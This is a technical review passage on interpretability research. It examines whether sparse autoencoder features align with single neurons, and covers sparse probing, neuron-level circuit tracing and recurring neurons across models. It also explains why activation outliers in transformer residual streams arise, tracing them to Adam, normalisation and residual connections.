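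The other features in a dictionary are not necessarily all artefacts. A JumpReLU transcoder for the same layer had about 67,000 features that recurred, and at most 13,000 of them matched a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain the remaining 54,000 or more, which are the best evidence in these experiments that some features not aligned with single neurons are more than an accident of one training run.

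### The influence of the starting weights

Some of the measured spread may be left over from random initialization. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's TopK transcoders, the encoder vectors of features that didn't match a neuron still had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their starting values, compared with nearly zero for features that did match one. If a decoder vector over 2,048 neurons kept that much of a random starting vector and had the rest of its length on one neuron, its N would be about 330. In the JumpReLU transcoder, most active features moved well away from their starting values, so this problem also depends on the training method.

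The researchers then started the encoder vectors near neuron directions instead, with a little noise, and set the decoder vectors to zero. The proportion of encoder vectors with a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron rose from 11 to 92 per cent, partly because they had started near neuron directions. The proportion of decoder vectors also rose, from 12 to 93 per cent, even though they had started at zero. Most features still failed the stricter test for neuron features. In one comparison, the new starting point raised the transcoder's unexplained variance only from 19.5 to 20.9 per cent.

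Two dictionaries can describe the same layer about equally well and give very different pictures of its alignment. Reconstruction quality doesn't show which picture is right, and other standard scores may not either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes autoencoders in which every decoder vector had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting vector. At least 64 per cent of each vector's squared length therefore lay along a random direction. These autoencoders explained 79 per cent of the variance and scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 85 per cent and 0.90 for normal ones. An autoencoder can thus give interpretable features and good reconstructions even when the spread of its decoder vectors mostly reflects their starting values.

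### Untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, automatic scores for interpretability and reconstruction were close to those for trained models. But features in the random models mostly responded to one token or a few, while those in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

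The experiment did not measure neuron alignment, but a calculation suggests what it would be in an untrained MLP layer. A feature for one token points roughly along that token's activation vector minus the average activation. With random weights, the inputs to the neurons are approximately Gaussian, and ReLU sets half of them to zero. The resulting direction has an N of about 0.63 times the number of neurons, close to the 0.64 for a random direction, but its kurtosis is about 5.4, compared with 3 for a random direction.

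The nonlinearity can therefore produce a kurtosis above 3 without any learning. Nanda's result that almost every feature exceeded the random baseline still shows that the neuron axes are special, but modest excesses don't show that training aligned features with them. Values in the hundreds or thousands are far higher than the nonlinearity alone produces.

### Controls for a measurement of alignment

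Random directions are the cheapest control, but they can't show what the autoencoder itself adds.

Rotating the activations tests whether the autoencoder itself creates alignment. We apply one random rotation to all of a layer's activation vectors, train the same kind of autoencoder on the rotated vectors and measure its decoder vectors against the new axes. These axes have no special role in the model, so any alignment with them beyond the random baseline must come from the autoencoder or its optimiser. If we then rotate the decoder vectors back, the distribution of N should match that of the original autoencoder. Random errors inflate N by the same amount on any set of axes, so this control can't detect them.

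An untrained copy of the network shows how much alignment arises without learning, but its weights should be of a realistic size. Heap and colleagues drew new random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix. This network's scores were closer to the trained model's than the scores at the model's actual initialization were.

Comparing runs with different seeds reveals random errors, and averaging the matched vectors slowly reduces them. If errors make up 10 per cent of the squared length of a one-neuron feature, averaging two runs lowers N from 153 to about 86. Song and colleagues found that two or three runs were enough to give a stable estimate of the average consistency.

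Planting features with a known direction would test the whole procedure. For example, we could add a fixed amount to one neuron's recorded activation on a random 0.1 per cent of tokens, train the autoencoder and compute N for the feature it finds. The true value of N is 1, so any excess over 1 is error for a feature of that frequency. The autoencoder may also miss the feature. When Korznikov and colleagues built data from 3,200 known features with realistic differences in frequency, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of them, nearly all among the most frequent. Those three designs still explained 71 per cent of the variance.

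## Evidence from probes and circuits that use no learned dictionary

Researchers can study neurons without an autoencoder, and so avoid its errors, by choosing a property and looking for the neurons that predict it, or by choosing a behaviour and looking for the neurons that produce it. Both methods often find small sets of neurons, which at first seems to conflict with the finding that most autoencoder features are spread over many neurons.

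### Sparse probing

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from a layer's activations. A k-sparse probe may use only k neurons. It computes

b + Σ cᵢxᵢ, where the sum runs over the k chosen neurons,

and predicts that the property is present if the result is positive. Researchers then plot accuracy against k. If the curve is almost flat from k = 1, a single neuron is enough to read the property. If it is still climbing at several hundred, the information is scattered.

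Finding the best k neurons is difficult because a layer of 8,192 neurons has over 33 million pairs. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues compared several shortcuts. The simplest ranks neurons by how much their average activation differs between inputs with and without the property, and it did about as well as methods that need far more computation.

The 2023 study covered seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and over 100 properties such as the language of a text, parts of speech and the occupation of a named person. The study measured accuracy with the F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. In the best layer for each property, the average score was 0.83 with one neuron and 0.89 with eight, compared with 0.57 and 0.76 for randomly chosen neurons. One neuron was therefore enough to detect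 most of what eight could, at least for properties people had thought to label.

One exception was a probe for false statements, which kept improving until it used about 1,024 neurons and reached 90 per cent accuracy. Gurnee and colleagues suspected that it was detecting surprising completions rather than falsehood.

The k that a probe needs can differ from the number of neurons a feature occupies. If a feature is spread evenly over 100 neurons that respond to nothing else, a probe can read it from any one of them. A probe may need two neurons to read a single-neuron feature exactly, as it would for the French feature in the earlier example of French and legal text. A probe's weights are a direction for detecting a property, so they are more like an encoder vector than a decoder vector.

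A large k can also mean that the property covers several narrower ones. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that each responded to athletes in one particular sport. A probe for "athlete" needs all of these neurons, although only one is active for any given athlete.

### Compound words and a random basis

The clearest cases of features spread over a few neurons were compound words. "Social security" means something that neither word means alone, but the model receives it as two tokens. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to distinguish each of 21 such phrases from phrases that shared only its first or only its second word. Many single neurons made this distinction almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text they also fired for many unrelated phrases.

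Adding neurons' activations together removed much of the ambiguity. For "social security", the sum of three neurons in one layer separated the phrase almost perfectly from all the other word combinations observed. For example, three neurons might each have an activation of 1 for the phrase and up to 2 for various others, with no other phrase activating more than one of the three. No single neuron would be reliable, but the sum would be 3 for "social security" and at most 2 for anything else. Summing works particularly well for phrases because two different two-word phrases can't end at the same token, so their activations never add up.

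With thousands of directions to choose from, some will predict any given phrase fairly well by luck, so these results alone don't show that the neuron axes are special. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared the neurons with an equal number of random directions, which they obtained by multiplying the activations by a random square matrix. In four early layers of Pythia-1B, they trained a one-coordinate probe on each of the most promising neurons and random directions. The top 50 neurons scored higher than the top 50 random directions, averaged over five random matrices.

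This control tests for a privileged basis because the random matrix is invertible and so loses no information. A probe that can use every coordinate can make the same predictions in either basis, so any difference between one-coordinate probes must come from the directions of the axes.

Comparing neurons with random directions is a sensitive test of whether the neuron basis is privileged, but a weak test of whether features align with single neurons. Each layer of Pythia-1B has 8,192 neurons, and the best of 8,192 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of only 0.04 to a given feature. A feature spread evenly over 400 neurons has a similarity of 0.05 to each of them, so geometry alone could give neurons a small advantage over random directions. As with autoencoders, an untrained network would be a useful second control.

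In most cases, one to five neurons stood out and a long tail of others was also predictive, as one would expect from partial alignment. When Gurnee and colleagues allowed the probes more coordinates, those in the neuron basis generally still had a lower loss. The loss fell steadily as the number of coordinates, k, increased, then leveled off. The researchers suggest that the value of k where this happens may indicate how many neurons represent a phrase.

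A neuron may predict a property even though the model doesn't use that neuron. One neuron in the smallest model seemed to respond only to French, and setting it to zero raised the loss on French text by an average of 8 per cent. Zeroing a French neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter model raised that loss by only 0.2 per cent. Zeroing individual neurons that predicted facts about people also had very little effect on the model's answers about them.

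### Tracing a circuit through neurons

Circuit tracing measures effects on the output directly. A circuit is a small part of the network that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. Its units can be autoencoder features, neurons or the coordinates of some other vector.

Arora and colleagues compared these options on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The secretaries near the cars", the model should score "have" higher than "has". They paired each example with one whose subject had the opposite number. They used four sentence patterns, each with 300 pairs for finding a circuit and 40 for testing it. The measure of behaviour, m, was the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the incorrect one.

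To test a circuit, they replaced the activation of every unit outside it with that unit's average over the dataset. If m(all) is the result for the intact model and m(none) the result with every unit replaced, then

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none)).

Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit's own units replaced and the others left alone. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 4 for the intact model and 0 with everything replaced. If m is 3.8 when only the circuit is kept and 0.2 when only the circuit is replaced, the circuit has a faithfulness of 0.95 and a completeness of 0.05. Both measures are needed because even when a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour, the remaining units might be able to produce it too. A completeness near 0 shows that they can't.

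There are too many possible sets of units to test them all, so researchers rank units by an attribution score, which estimates each unit's effect, and keep the highest. The usual method, integrated gradients, multiplies the difference in a unit's activation between the two sentences by the average gradient of m as the activation moves from one value to the other. Arora and colleagues computed this in ten steps. They also tried RelP (relevance patching), which needs only one gradient computation. RelP treats parts of the network, including the attention weights and the scaling inside each nonlinearity, as constants during that computation, so the network becomes nearly linear around the input.

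RelP also halves the gradient in gated layers to avoid counting each activation twice. For example, if the two factors in a gated neuron are 2 and 3, the activation is 6, but multiplying each factor by its gradient and adding the results gives 2·3 + 3·2 = 12. These approximations affect only the ranking, since the researchers tested every circuit on the original model.

With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were somewhat larger than autoencoder feature circuits of the same quality. RelP closed the gap, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Neurons were also competitive with autoencoder features in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and wider autoencoders made little difference.

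The same neuron at two token positions counts as two units, so a circuit of 200 units can contain fewer than 200 distinct neurons. The autoencoder circuits could also include the autoencoder's reconstruction error as a single unit, although that error is a whole vector. The neurons matched the autoencoders even though this rule favours the autoencoders.

Counting units is also fairer than comparing percentages. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists 239,616 MLP neurons in Gemma 2 2B and 425,984 features in a set of residual-stream autoencoders for the same model. Only about 10,700 to 31,100 of those features had a non-zero attribution score on a given example, because most were inactive. Neurons in such a model are rarely exactly zero, so there are many more active candidates for a neuron circuit than for a feature circuit.

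### Activations instead of outputs

Neurons looked much worse in earlier comparisons, largely because those comparisons treated the coordinates of the MLP output as the neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations just before the down-projection. With integrated gradients, this change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

Suppose one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B carries all the information about whether the subject is plural. The circuit needs only one unit in that layer if we measure it in neuron activations. But the neuron's output weights spread the same information over the 4,096 coordinates of the layer's output. If those weights resemble a random direction and later layers read along it, keeping 90 per cent of the effect takes about 1,800 coordinates, or 44 per cent of them. Neurons in the same layer can share output coordinates, so the ratio of coordinates to neurons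 for a whole circuit should be smaller than 1,800 to 1.

Arora and colleagues attribute the gap to the privileged basis, since an elementwise nonlinearity acts on the activations but not on the outputs. The attribution scores fit this explanation. Activations had more extreme scores than outputs, so fewer units made up a given share of the effect. The highest-scoring activation units were spread through the model's depth, while the highest-scoring output units were concentrated in the last two layers.

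However, the comparison changes more than the choice of axes. In this model, a layer's activation vector has 14,336 coordinates and its output has 4,096, so the down-projection discards part of the activation vector. Rotating the activations at random and tracing the circuit again would isolate the effect of the axes, as the random matrix did for probes.

### What the neurons in a circuit respond to

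Arora and colleagues also traced circuits for questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in instruction-tuned Llama. After excluding 12 neurons that appeared in every circuit, they found 257 that passed the attribution threshold for this question. They picked out 23 with meaningful automatically generated descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state.

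Changing the activation of one neuron alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the 50 such questions tested.

On addition problems, they looked for neurons whose attribution scores depended on the last digit of the sum, and found at least one strong example for each of the ten digits. To check for false positives, they also looked for neurons whose scores depended on the sum's remainder after division by 3, 7 and other numbers with no special role in decimal arithmetic, and found none. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes related work that found small sets of neurons for arithmetic rules of thumb, such as detecting the range in which a number falls.

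The arithmetic neurons also do other things, so a neuron can have a clear role in one task without having a single meaning overall. For example, one neuron tracks sums ending in 7, and its automatically generated description mentions years ending in 7 in texts about US presidents.

A small circuit can still be hard to understand. Arora and colleagues traced the connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons for subject–verb agreement and needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80 per cent faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

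### Neurons that recur across models

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for neurons that recur in separately trained models, whereas both methods above begin with a property or task chosen by people. They ran two models on the same 10 million tokens and correlated every neuron in one with every neuron in the other. They counted a pair as a "Rosetta neuron" if each neuron was the other's best match. This rule sets no minimum correlation, but it produced few matches in untrained models, and only 20 to 100 when the researchers shuffled one model's inputs.

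In language models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, the number of recurring neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons therefore has three to five times as many recurring ones, and their share of the total is between a third and a half of the smaller model's. Vision models gave similar exponents, except the DINOv3 family, which showed no clear trend.

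To explain this, Dravid and colleagues define an isolation score for each feature. Let W_jr be the strength with which feature r contributes to neuron j, when the feature's own activity has a variance of 1, and let σ² be a fixed amount of noise. The score is the largest value, over all neurons j, of

W_jr² / (σ² + Σ W_jk²), where the sum runs over the other features k.

The isolation score measures how far a feature dominates its best neuron, not how much of the feature lies on that neuron. The table shows both measures for the earlier example of three features on three neurons, with σ² = 0.1.

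| Feature | Weights on neurons 1, 2 and 3 | Largest share of squared length | Isolation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text | 1, 0, 0 | 100% | 2.2 |
| Legal text | 0.6, 0.8, 0 | 64% | 6.4 |
| Computer code | 0, 0, 1 | 100% | 10 |

The French feature is perfectly aligned but has the lowest isolation score, because it shares its neuron with legal text.

In this model, the total isolation a network can give its features is limited in proportion to its number of neurons, n. Giving feature r an isolation score of s_r yields a gain of w_r · log(1 + s_r). Features are ranked by importance, and the importance w_r falls off as r^(−β), with β above 1. The best allocation isolates the most important features and leaves the rest mixed. The number of features above any fixed score then grows as n^(1/β), more slowly than n. The measured exponents imply a β between about 1.4 and 2, but they are not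 a very strict test of the theory because β is not known in advance.

A better test is whether, as predicted, the isolated features become cleaner as models grow while the average isolation of the others falls. Computing isolation scores for a real language model requires knowing its features, so Dravid and colleagues used a substitute. They compared each neuron's output weights with the vector for every token in the vocabulary and calculated the excess kurtosis of the similarities, which is high if the neuron affects a few tokens much more than the rest. The average kurtosis rose with model size for recurring neurons and stayed near zero for the others.

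They also used only the activations of one recurring neuron that responded to JavaScript to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in six programming languages, with an F1 score of 0.98. A non-recurring neuron from the same layer that also seemed to respond to JavaScript scored 0.09.

Larger models thus appear to have more neurons with clear meanings, but these make up a smaller share of all neurons. This kurtosis is computed across tokens for each neuron rather than across neurons for each feature, so it can't show how many neurons a typical feature occupies. Gurnee and colleagues addressed that question more directly with sparse probes, which needed fewer neurons on average in larger Pythia models. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to read from a few neurons, but model size made little difference for parts of speech and compound words.

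### Spread-out features and small circuits

In Nanda's one-layer model, 92 per cent of features were dense, yet about 200 neurons, an average of about six per layer, are enough for subject–verb agreement in a 32-layer model. These results conflict even if the task uses only a few features, because a circuit has to include the neurons needed for every feature it uses. If one of those features needed 900 neurons in some layer, the circuit would have at least 900.

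Part of the answer may be that the two kinds of study measure different features. Counts of dense features weight every dictionary entry equally, while a circuit includes only the features that affect the output. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the transcoder features that match single neurons account for most of a transcoder's faithfulness to the original model. Those features also match the layer's local input–output behaviour, as measured by its derivatives, whereas the others do not. If this explanation is right, the features in a circuit should be much more concentrated than the average feature in the same dictionary.

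The models also differ. Nanda studied a small model with ordinary GELU layers, and Arora and colleagues suggest that gated layers may let a model represent more features without losing sparsity. If so, the same kind of autoencoder should find more concentrated features in a gated model than in an otherwise identical ungated one. Their comparison can't test this because none of its autoencoders was trained on neuron activations.

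A feature may also use different neurons in different contexts. Suppose "plural" occurs in 20 kinds of context, each with its own five neurons. If an autoencoder represents all of them with one feature, its decoder vector could be spread evenly over 100 neurons, although only five are active at a time. Tracing a circuit on one sentence pattern would find only the five neurons used in that context. The separate neurons for different sports show that a broad category can be represented this way.

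If this is the main explanation, circuits for plurals in different languages or constructions should share few neurons, and larger dictionaries should split the broad feature into more concentrated ones. The evidence on the first prediction is mixed. One neuron in the agreement circuit fires on plural nouns in several languages. Another responds to the English word "it" and, with the opposite sign, to various Russian nouns and pronouns.

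A neuron's share of a feature's squared length can differ from its share of the feature's effect on the output. If the feature changes neuron i's activation in proportion to wᵢ, and gᵢ is the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, the neuron contributes wᵢgᵢ to the effect. It contributes wᵢ² to the squared length, so the two shares match only if the gradient is proportional to the feature's weights.

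A feature of length one in a layer of 2,048 neurons could have weights of 0.29 on four neurons, with the rest of its squared length spread evenly over the others. Its ten largest weights would account for 34 per cent of its squared length, so Nanda would have classed it as dense. Its effective number of neurons would be about 1,440, higher than for a random direction. But if later layers responded only to the four large weights, a circuit of those four neurons would still reproduce the feature's whole effect.

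If this explanation is right, removing a feature's many small weights would barely change the model's output, and the effective number of neurons would fall sharply when calculated from wᵢgᵢ instead of wᵢ. Some difference of this kind is almost certain, because decoder vectors include parts that the down-projection discards and probably some estimation error.

One experiment could distinguish between these explanations. It would train an autoencoder on the neuron activations of a model like Llama 3.1 8B, trace the agreement circuit in both neurons and features, and compare three numbers for each feature in the circuit: the effective number of neurons in its decoder vector, the same number weighted by gradients, and the number of neurons that carry it on individual inputs. If the circuit's features are unusually concentrated, the first number will already be small. If the features use different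 neurons in different contexts, only the third will be small on every input, and the set of neurons will change between inputs. If most of the decoder vectors' length has no effect, the second will be far below the first.

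## Coordinate alignment in the residual stream and the role of the optimiser

An MLP layer's nonlinearity encourages features to align with the neuron axes. The residual stream has no such nonlinearity, but in trained language models a few of its coordinates still take far larger values than the rest. Much of the evidence points to the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, although normalisation layers and residual connections also seem to contribute.

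### Why the stream should have no special axes

The stream's axes are arbitrary for the same reason as those of a linear layer: the matrices around it can absorb a rotation. If we replace r with Rr, we can replace each reading matrix W_in with W_inR⁻¹ and each writing matrix W_out with RW_out. Then

(W_inR⁻¹)(Rr) = W_in r, and Rr + RW_out x = R(r + W_out x).

If we rotate the residual stream and adjust each layer's weights to match, each layer receives the same numbers as before and its output is rotated with the stream. The final matrix, which turns the stream into scores for the next token, can absorb the rotation too, so the model's predictions stay the same. A large feature should therefore point in an arbitrary direction. In a stream with 1,280 coordinates, it would typically contribute about 1/√1,280 of its length, or 3 per cent, to each coordinate.

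Tim Dettmers found that certain coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. In a random direction with 1,280 coordinates, by contrast, the largest is typically only about 3.5 times the root mean square. Elhage and colleagues distinguished the question of what Dettmers's outliers represent from the question of why they lie on individual coordinates, and their experiments on the residual stream address the second.

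### Ruling out normalisation and rounding

The model in these experiments had 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates. Elhage and colleagues first followed Dettmers in counting any value with magnitude above 6 as an outlier. Over 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer exceeded that threshold at least once. This count does not distinguish a coordinate that exceeds the threshold on one token from one that always exceeds it, and it depends on the overall scale of the stream.

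They therefore switched to kurtosis, calculated over the coordinates of each token's vector and averaged over tokens. It was far above 3, the value for a stream without special axes. When they applied a random rotation to the recorded vectors, it fell to almost exactly 3. This drop is a check on the measure but is little evidence about the model, because a random rotation would give about 3 even for a vector with a single non-zero coordinate.

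LayerNorm, which normalises the stream before each layer, was the first suspected cause of the outliers. It depends on the axes because it subtracts the mean of the coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a version that instead divides the vector by its root mean square and multiplies the result by one learned number, so it commutes with every rotation. The model performed as well as the original. Its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed, so the outliers can arise without LayerNorm's dependence on the axes.

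Rounding error was the next possible explanation for the alignment. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and in a common 16-bit format the numbers just below 1,000 are 0.5 apart, so adding 0.1 to 900 leaves it unchanged. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested that keeping large features on separate coordinates might protect small ones from such errors.

If a trained model relied on rounding, rotating its residual stream should increase its loss. Elhage and colleagues took the model with the modified normalisation and multiplied all its reading and writing matrices by a random rotation or its inverse, as in the algebra above. The loss was about 3.02 before the rotation and changed by much less than it varies between random seeds. This rules out a significant role for rounding when the trained model makes predictions, but rounding could still have affected the gradients during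 training.

They therefore trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In the "shared rotation" model, every layer received Rr instead of r and rotated its output back before adding it to the stream. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and every write had its own rotation. Both models learned as well as the baseline.

| Model | Kurtosis in the stream | Kurtosis where the MLP layers read |
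|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Far above 3 | Far above 3 |
| Shared rotation | Almost exactly 3 | About as high as the baseline |
| Independent rotations | Almost exactly 3 | Slightly raised, mostly in early layers |

With exact arithmetic, the shared-rotation model would be equivalent to the baseline with its residual stream expressed in different axes. Only rounding in the stream could make the two models behave differently, and rounding had no such effect. The outliers stayed aligned with the axes of the layers' weights and disappeared from the axes in which the computer stored the stream.

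Using independent rotations changes the model more substantially. A coordinate for one layer is an arbitrary direction for the next, so the layers can't reinforce one another's large coordinates. This model has almost no outliers, which suggests that each layer is only weakly biased towards its own axes and that large values appear when many layers share the same axes. The loss is unchanged, so this model did not need the large values.

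After these experiments, the optimiser, Adam, was the strongest remaining candidate among the operations that treat coordinates separately. Elhage and colleagues called their conclusion provisional because they had reached it by elimination. They had not trained a model with a different optimiser, and they could not rule out a mechanism that nobody had thought of.

### Why Adam depends on the axes

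For every weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. It then changes the weight by

−η · m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. At the first step, after a standard correction for starting both averages at zero, m is the gradient g and v is g². The ratio is then 1 or −1, so every weight with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount.

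For the gradient (3, 4), Adam's first step points along (1, 1), ignoring the minus sign. If we rotate the axes so that the gradient becomes (5, 0), the first step points along (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the original axes. The direction of the step therefore depends on the choice of axes.

Plain gradient descent does not depend on the choice of axes. Its step is −ηg on the original axes and −ηRg on the rotated ones, which is the same step in different coordinates. In the example, it moves along (3, 4) either way. Adding momentum makes no difference, because averaging rotated gradients gives the same result as rotating their average. Adam depends on the axes because it squares each coordinate of the gradient separately.

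The two Adam steps in the example are only 8 degrees apart, but the difference can be much larger with more weights. The cosine similarity between the gradient and Adam's first step is √(N/n), where n is the number of weights and N is the effective number of weights, calculated from the gradient. The similarity is 0.99 for the gradient (3, 4). If N is a hundredth of n, the similarity is 0.1, and Adam moves almost at right angles to the direction of plain gradient descent.

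Adam seems to benefit from these axes. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) found that a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters learned significantly less well with Adam after a rotation mixed its weights. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that Adam performed worse as rotations mixed weights more widely, but as well as before when each rotation mixed only the incoming weights of one output neuron. Rotating the residual stream rotates the matrices that read from it in this harmless way. That may partly explain why the models with built-in rotations trained normally even though Adam generally needs its axes.

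### Replacing Adam

One direct test trained the same 12-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) plus momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 during training with Adam but stayed near zero with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which is why the experiment used such a small model. Because the losses matched, the absence of outliers with SGD can't be explained simply by the model having learned less. *S2D* (2026), a paper on model compression, cites this kind of result as evidence that extreme values are a preventable by-product of Adam.

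Compression has motivated much of the later work, because one huge value forces a low-precision format to round all the others coarsely. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared more optimisers on a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters in *From Attention to Activation*. They also built OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, takes Adam's step and rotates the result back, as in the example with (3, 4).

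| Optimiser | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, trained 8 times longer | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, trained 8 times longer | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

RMSProp produces outliers even though it keeps only Adam's average of squared gradients and not its average of gradients, so the squared average is enough to produce them. OrthoAdam is the most informative comparison because it matches Adam in training time and nearly matches it in perplexity, which leaves the choice of axes as the main difference.

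All the models in the table also used a single scale for the whole vector in the normalisation layers and a modified softmax that lets an attention head attend to nothing. OrthoAdam didn't remove the outliers without both changes. Models trained with it had a kurtosis of 381 when each coordinate had its own normalisation scale and 323 with the ordinary softmax.

Elhage and colleagues removed LayerNorm's separate scales and still found outliers, which showed that the scales are not necessary for them. But the model was trained with Adam, which could produce outliers itself, so the experiment could not rule out that the scales contribute too. Kaul and colleagues later removed Adam's preference for the axes and found that separate scales were enough to maintain outliers.

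The softmax result is harder to explain. Kaul and colleagues attribute a pattern in attention to softmax, which forces each head to attend to something, often the first token. They treat outliers as a separate phenomenon and attribute them mainly to optimisers like Adam, but they find it plausible that the attention pattern contributes to the most extreme outliers, which occur on the first token. In a longer-trained GPT-2 model, OrthoAdam alone reduced kurtosis on later tokens from 142 to 20, but on the first token only from 515 to 446, which would fit such a link. In a Llama 2 model of similar size, however, OrthoAdam alone did not change kurtosis on the first token or later ones, while combining it with the softmax change reduced kurtosis on later tokens from 170 to 7. Softmax acts on attention scores, not on the stream's coordinates, so it does not obviously explain why large values would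 lie on an axis. Some part of training may still have favoured the original axes.

### The amount of adaptivity

Adam can also behave roughly like plain gradient descent when ε is much larger than √v, because the division then has almost the same effect on every weight and the step is nearly proportional to m. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) raised ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ and found smaller outliers. Lower learning rates had the same effect. They also analysed individual updates and attributed most of the growth in kurtosis to terms that depend on higher powers of the learning rate, which may explain why large steps matter so much.

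They also tested SOAP, which runs Adam on axes derived from the gradients, and a redesigned transformer block. The new block drops the usual normalisation layers, scales down what each layer adds to the stream and controls the attention scores separately. The table gives their measure of outliers for 125-million-parameter models. They computed each coordinate's root mean square over many tokens and took the kurtosis of those values about zero, so a stream whose coordinates all have the same root mean square scores 1, not 3.

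| Block | AdamW (a variant of Adam) | SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.4 | 5.1 |
| Redesigned | 12.0 | 1.2 |

Either change removed most of the effect without making the models worse at predicting text. He et al. conclude that the extreme outliers in large language models come from an interaction between standard normalisation layers and optimisers that adapt to each coordinate separately.

An identity in their paper suggests how such an interaction could work. Scale the activations so that their mean square is 1, and let K be the measure in the table, d the number of coordinates, C_jk the average product of coordinates j and k over n tokens, and x_a the vector for token a. Then

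d·K + Σ C_jk² = (1/n²) Σ (x_a·x_b)²,

where the first sum runs over pairs of different coordinates and the second over all pairs of tokens. The right-hand side is large when the tokens' vectors all point in similar directions. Rotating the stream can't change it, because rotation preserves dot products, but it can shift the total between the two terms on the left. If every token has the vector (1.41, 0), K is 2, the highest possible value for two coordinates. After a 45-degree rotation every vector is (1, 1), and K is 1.

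Similarity between token vectors therefore limits how large the outliers can be, and the choice of axes determines how much of that similarity appears as large coordinates. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, kurtosis in the layer with the worst outliers peaked above 1,000, and the average similarity between that layer's token vectors exceeded 0.8. The architecture affects this similarity, while an optimiser like Adam could cause the preference for particular axes.

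### Residual connections as a cause

Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues put more weight on the architecture in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (May 2026). They argue that residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input, drive activations away from a Gaussian distribution. In a transformer without them, each layer's output replaces its input.

Their argument starts from the observation that mixing coordinates makes heavy tails lighter. Suppose a new coordinate is a weighted sum of independent old ones, all with the same variance and excess kurtosis γ. The sum has excess kurtosis γ/PR, where PR is the participation ratio of the weights. With even weights on 768 coordinates, this is γ/768, so one well-mixed layer removes nearly all of the excess. The nonlinearity adds some back, but the next layer's mixing removes most of it.

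A residual connection carries each coordinate forward without mixing it with the others. If the layer adds an independent Gaussian contribution with a tenth of that coordinate's variance, the excess kurtosis falls only from γ to γ/1.1², or 83 per cent of its previous value. By this argument, residual connections preserve heavy tails that something else has created. The proof also assumes that all coordinates have the same variance, so it does not directly apply to a stream in which one coordinate is always much larger than the others.

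The experiments used 24-layer models with 194 million parameters and a residual stream of 768 coordinates. KL Shampoo, one of the optimisers, rescales the gradient along directions calculated from whole weight matrices instead of treating each weight separately. Orthogonal initialisation starts the weight matrices as scaled rotations, which mix coordinates without stretching some directions more than others.

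| Residual connections | Optimiser | Initial weights | Average excess kurtosis after 50,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | AdamW | Standard | 23,142 |
| Yes | KL Shampoo | Standard | 186 |
| Yes | KL Shampoo | Orthogonal | 115 |
| No | KL Shampoo | Orthogonal | 0.01 |

The last two models had the same training recipe, including an adjustment to attention in deeper layers, and differed only in their residual connections, so comparing them gives strong evidence that residual connections affect the measured kurtosis. But changing the optimiser in a residual model had already reduced kurtosis by a factor of 124. The residual-free model barely trained with AdamW. Its loss was still 6.48 after 20,000 steps, while the full recipe reached 2.67. We therefore lack the comparison that would most clearly separate the effect of the optimiser from that of residual connections, and we don't know whether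 a well-trained residual-free model would develop outliers under Adam.

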